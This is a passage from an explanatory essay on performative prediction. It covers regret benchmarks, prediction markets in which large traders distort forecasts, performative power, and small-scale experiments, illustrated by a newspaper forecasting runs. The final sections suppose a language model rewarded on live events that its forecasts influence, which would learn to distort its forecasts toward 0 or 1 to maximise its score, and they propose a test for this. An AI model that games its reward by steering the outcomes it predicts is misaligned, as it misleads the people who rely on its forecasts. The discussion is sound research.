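The expert must not know the outcomes. An expert who knew them would forecast 1 before every run and 0 otherwise, and so get a perfect quadratic score of zero. The newspaper's regret would then be the negative of its own score, and it would reduce that regret by maximising S(p, f(p)).

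*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) instead compares a model's loss with the lowest loss any other model would have had if it had been used instead, on the data its use would have produced. For the newspaper, the benchmark is the score it would have earned by printing the best possible figure every time.

| Figure printed every time | Average shortfall against the expert | Average shortfall against the best figure to print |
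|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.85 | 0.011 | 0 |

Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that methods converging to stable models generally have a persistent regret by this standard. Their own algorithm finds the optimal model while trying out few bad ones. A trainer sees the outcomes as well as the loss, so the algorithm can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data.

In the running example, suppose the newspaper has printed 0.7 often enough to know that f(0.7) is 0.7, and knows that the slope of f is always between −0.3 and 0.3. If it printed 0.4, the probability of a run would then be at least 0.61, and the score at most −0.282. Since 0.7 earns −0.210, the newspaper can rule out 0.4 without ever printing it. The same reasoning rules out everything below 0.625, so the newspaper can concentrate its search on higher figures. The weaker the forecast's influence, the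 more the newspaper learns about other forecasts from printing one. If the forecast had no influence at all, the newspaper could find the best figure by printing any one forecast and observing enough outcomes.

### Many small traders

Influence also loses its hold on a forecast when many forecasters share it. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market in which each trader submits a probability and earns a score for it. The market's published figure is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and f maps that published figure to the real probability. A trader with a share w changes the real probability by only w times f′ for each unit of change in the submitted probability. At equilibrium under the quadratic score, a trader who submits pᵢ strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore wrong by

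pᵢ − f(p̂) = w × f′(p̂) × (pᵢ − ½),

where p̂ is the market's figure. If n traders with equal capital all submit the same probability in the running example, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Number of traders | Published figure | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 0.709 | 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.700 |

Each trader maximises the expected score rather than trying to be honest, and it takes all of its own influence into account. But a trader with a small share has little to gain from distortion.

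A single large trader can make the market's forecast inaccurate even when other traders forecast accurately. Suppose one trader holds half the capital and thousands of tiny ones hold the rest. At equilibrium the large trader submits about 0.745, the market publishes 0.726, and the tiny traders all submit the real probability, 0.708. Treutlein and Hudson remark that readers might then prefer to follow the small traders, but that this would break the model's assumption that the public responds to the market's figure. Their analysis also assumes that every trader knows f, and it doesn't establish when an equilibrium exists. Traders with private information would complicate it further.

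Their result adapts one from *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), a paper on competition between digital platforms. The paper defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A firm can reduce its prediction errors by learning about its users or by steering them toward behaviour that is easier to predict. The paper proves that performative power limits the gain from steering, but this limit can be far above the true gain. For example, a newspaper that currently prints 0.7 as the probability of a run could move that probability by at most 0.21, by printing 0. The inequality then allows a gain from steering of up to 0.84, while the true gain is 0.009.

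They also consider many firms that split the same users equally and have the same loss. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model, even though every firm takes its influence into account. If the firms collude, they have the power of a monopoly and all choose the performatively optimal model. In the running example, a hundred traders publish 0.701 if they act separately and 0.85 if they collude.

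### Experiments with trained systems

These results are mostly theorems and small calculations. Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations that computed the score-maximising forecasts directly instead of training a forecaster. Bell and colleagues tested learners that stored one number for each action. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also face small problems, with a single state and a finite set of outcomes. None of these experiments trained a language model on events that its forecasts affect, so the correspondence with ratifiable choices remains untested for such models.

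The theory suggests that trouble is likely when a model's forecasts can affect the outcomes they are scored against. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have already written. Its predictions can't alter that text, so every method in this section favours accuracy. The same holds if they later reward the model for forecasting events whose outcomes are already on record. But if they use policy gradients to reward it for its scores on live events, and the public sees its forecasts, the influence term returns.

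Researchers could test this in a simulated world with a known influence function. The running example would make a poor test because distortion earns so little extra reward that a model might fail to find 0.85 only because of noise. With f(p) = 0.9p + 0.07, the self-consistent forecast is still 0.7 and scores −0.21, but a forecast of 1 scores −0.03. A model trained on recorded outcomes should settle near 0.7, while one trained on its rewards should move to 0 or 1.
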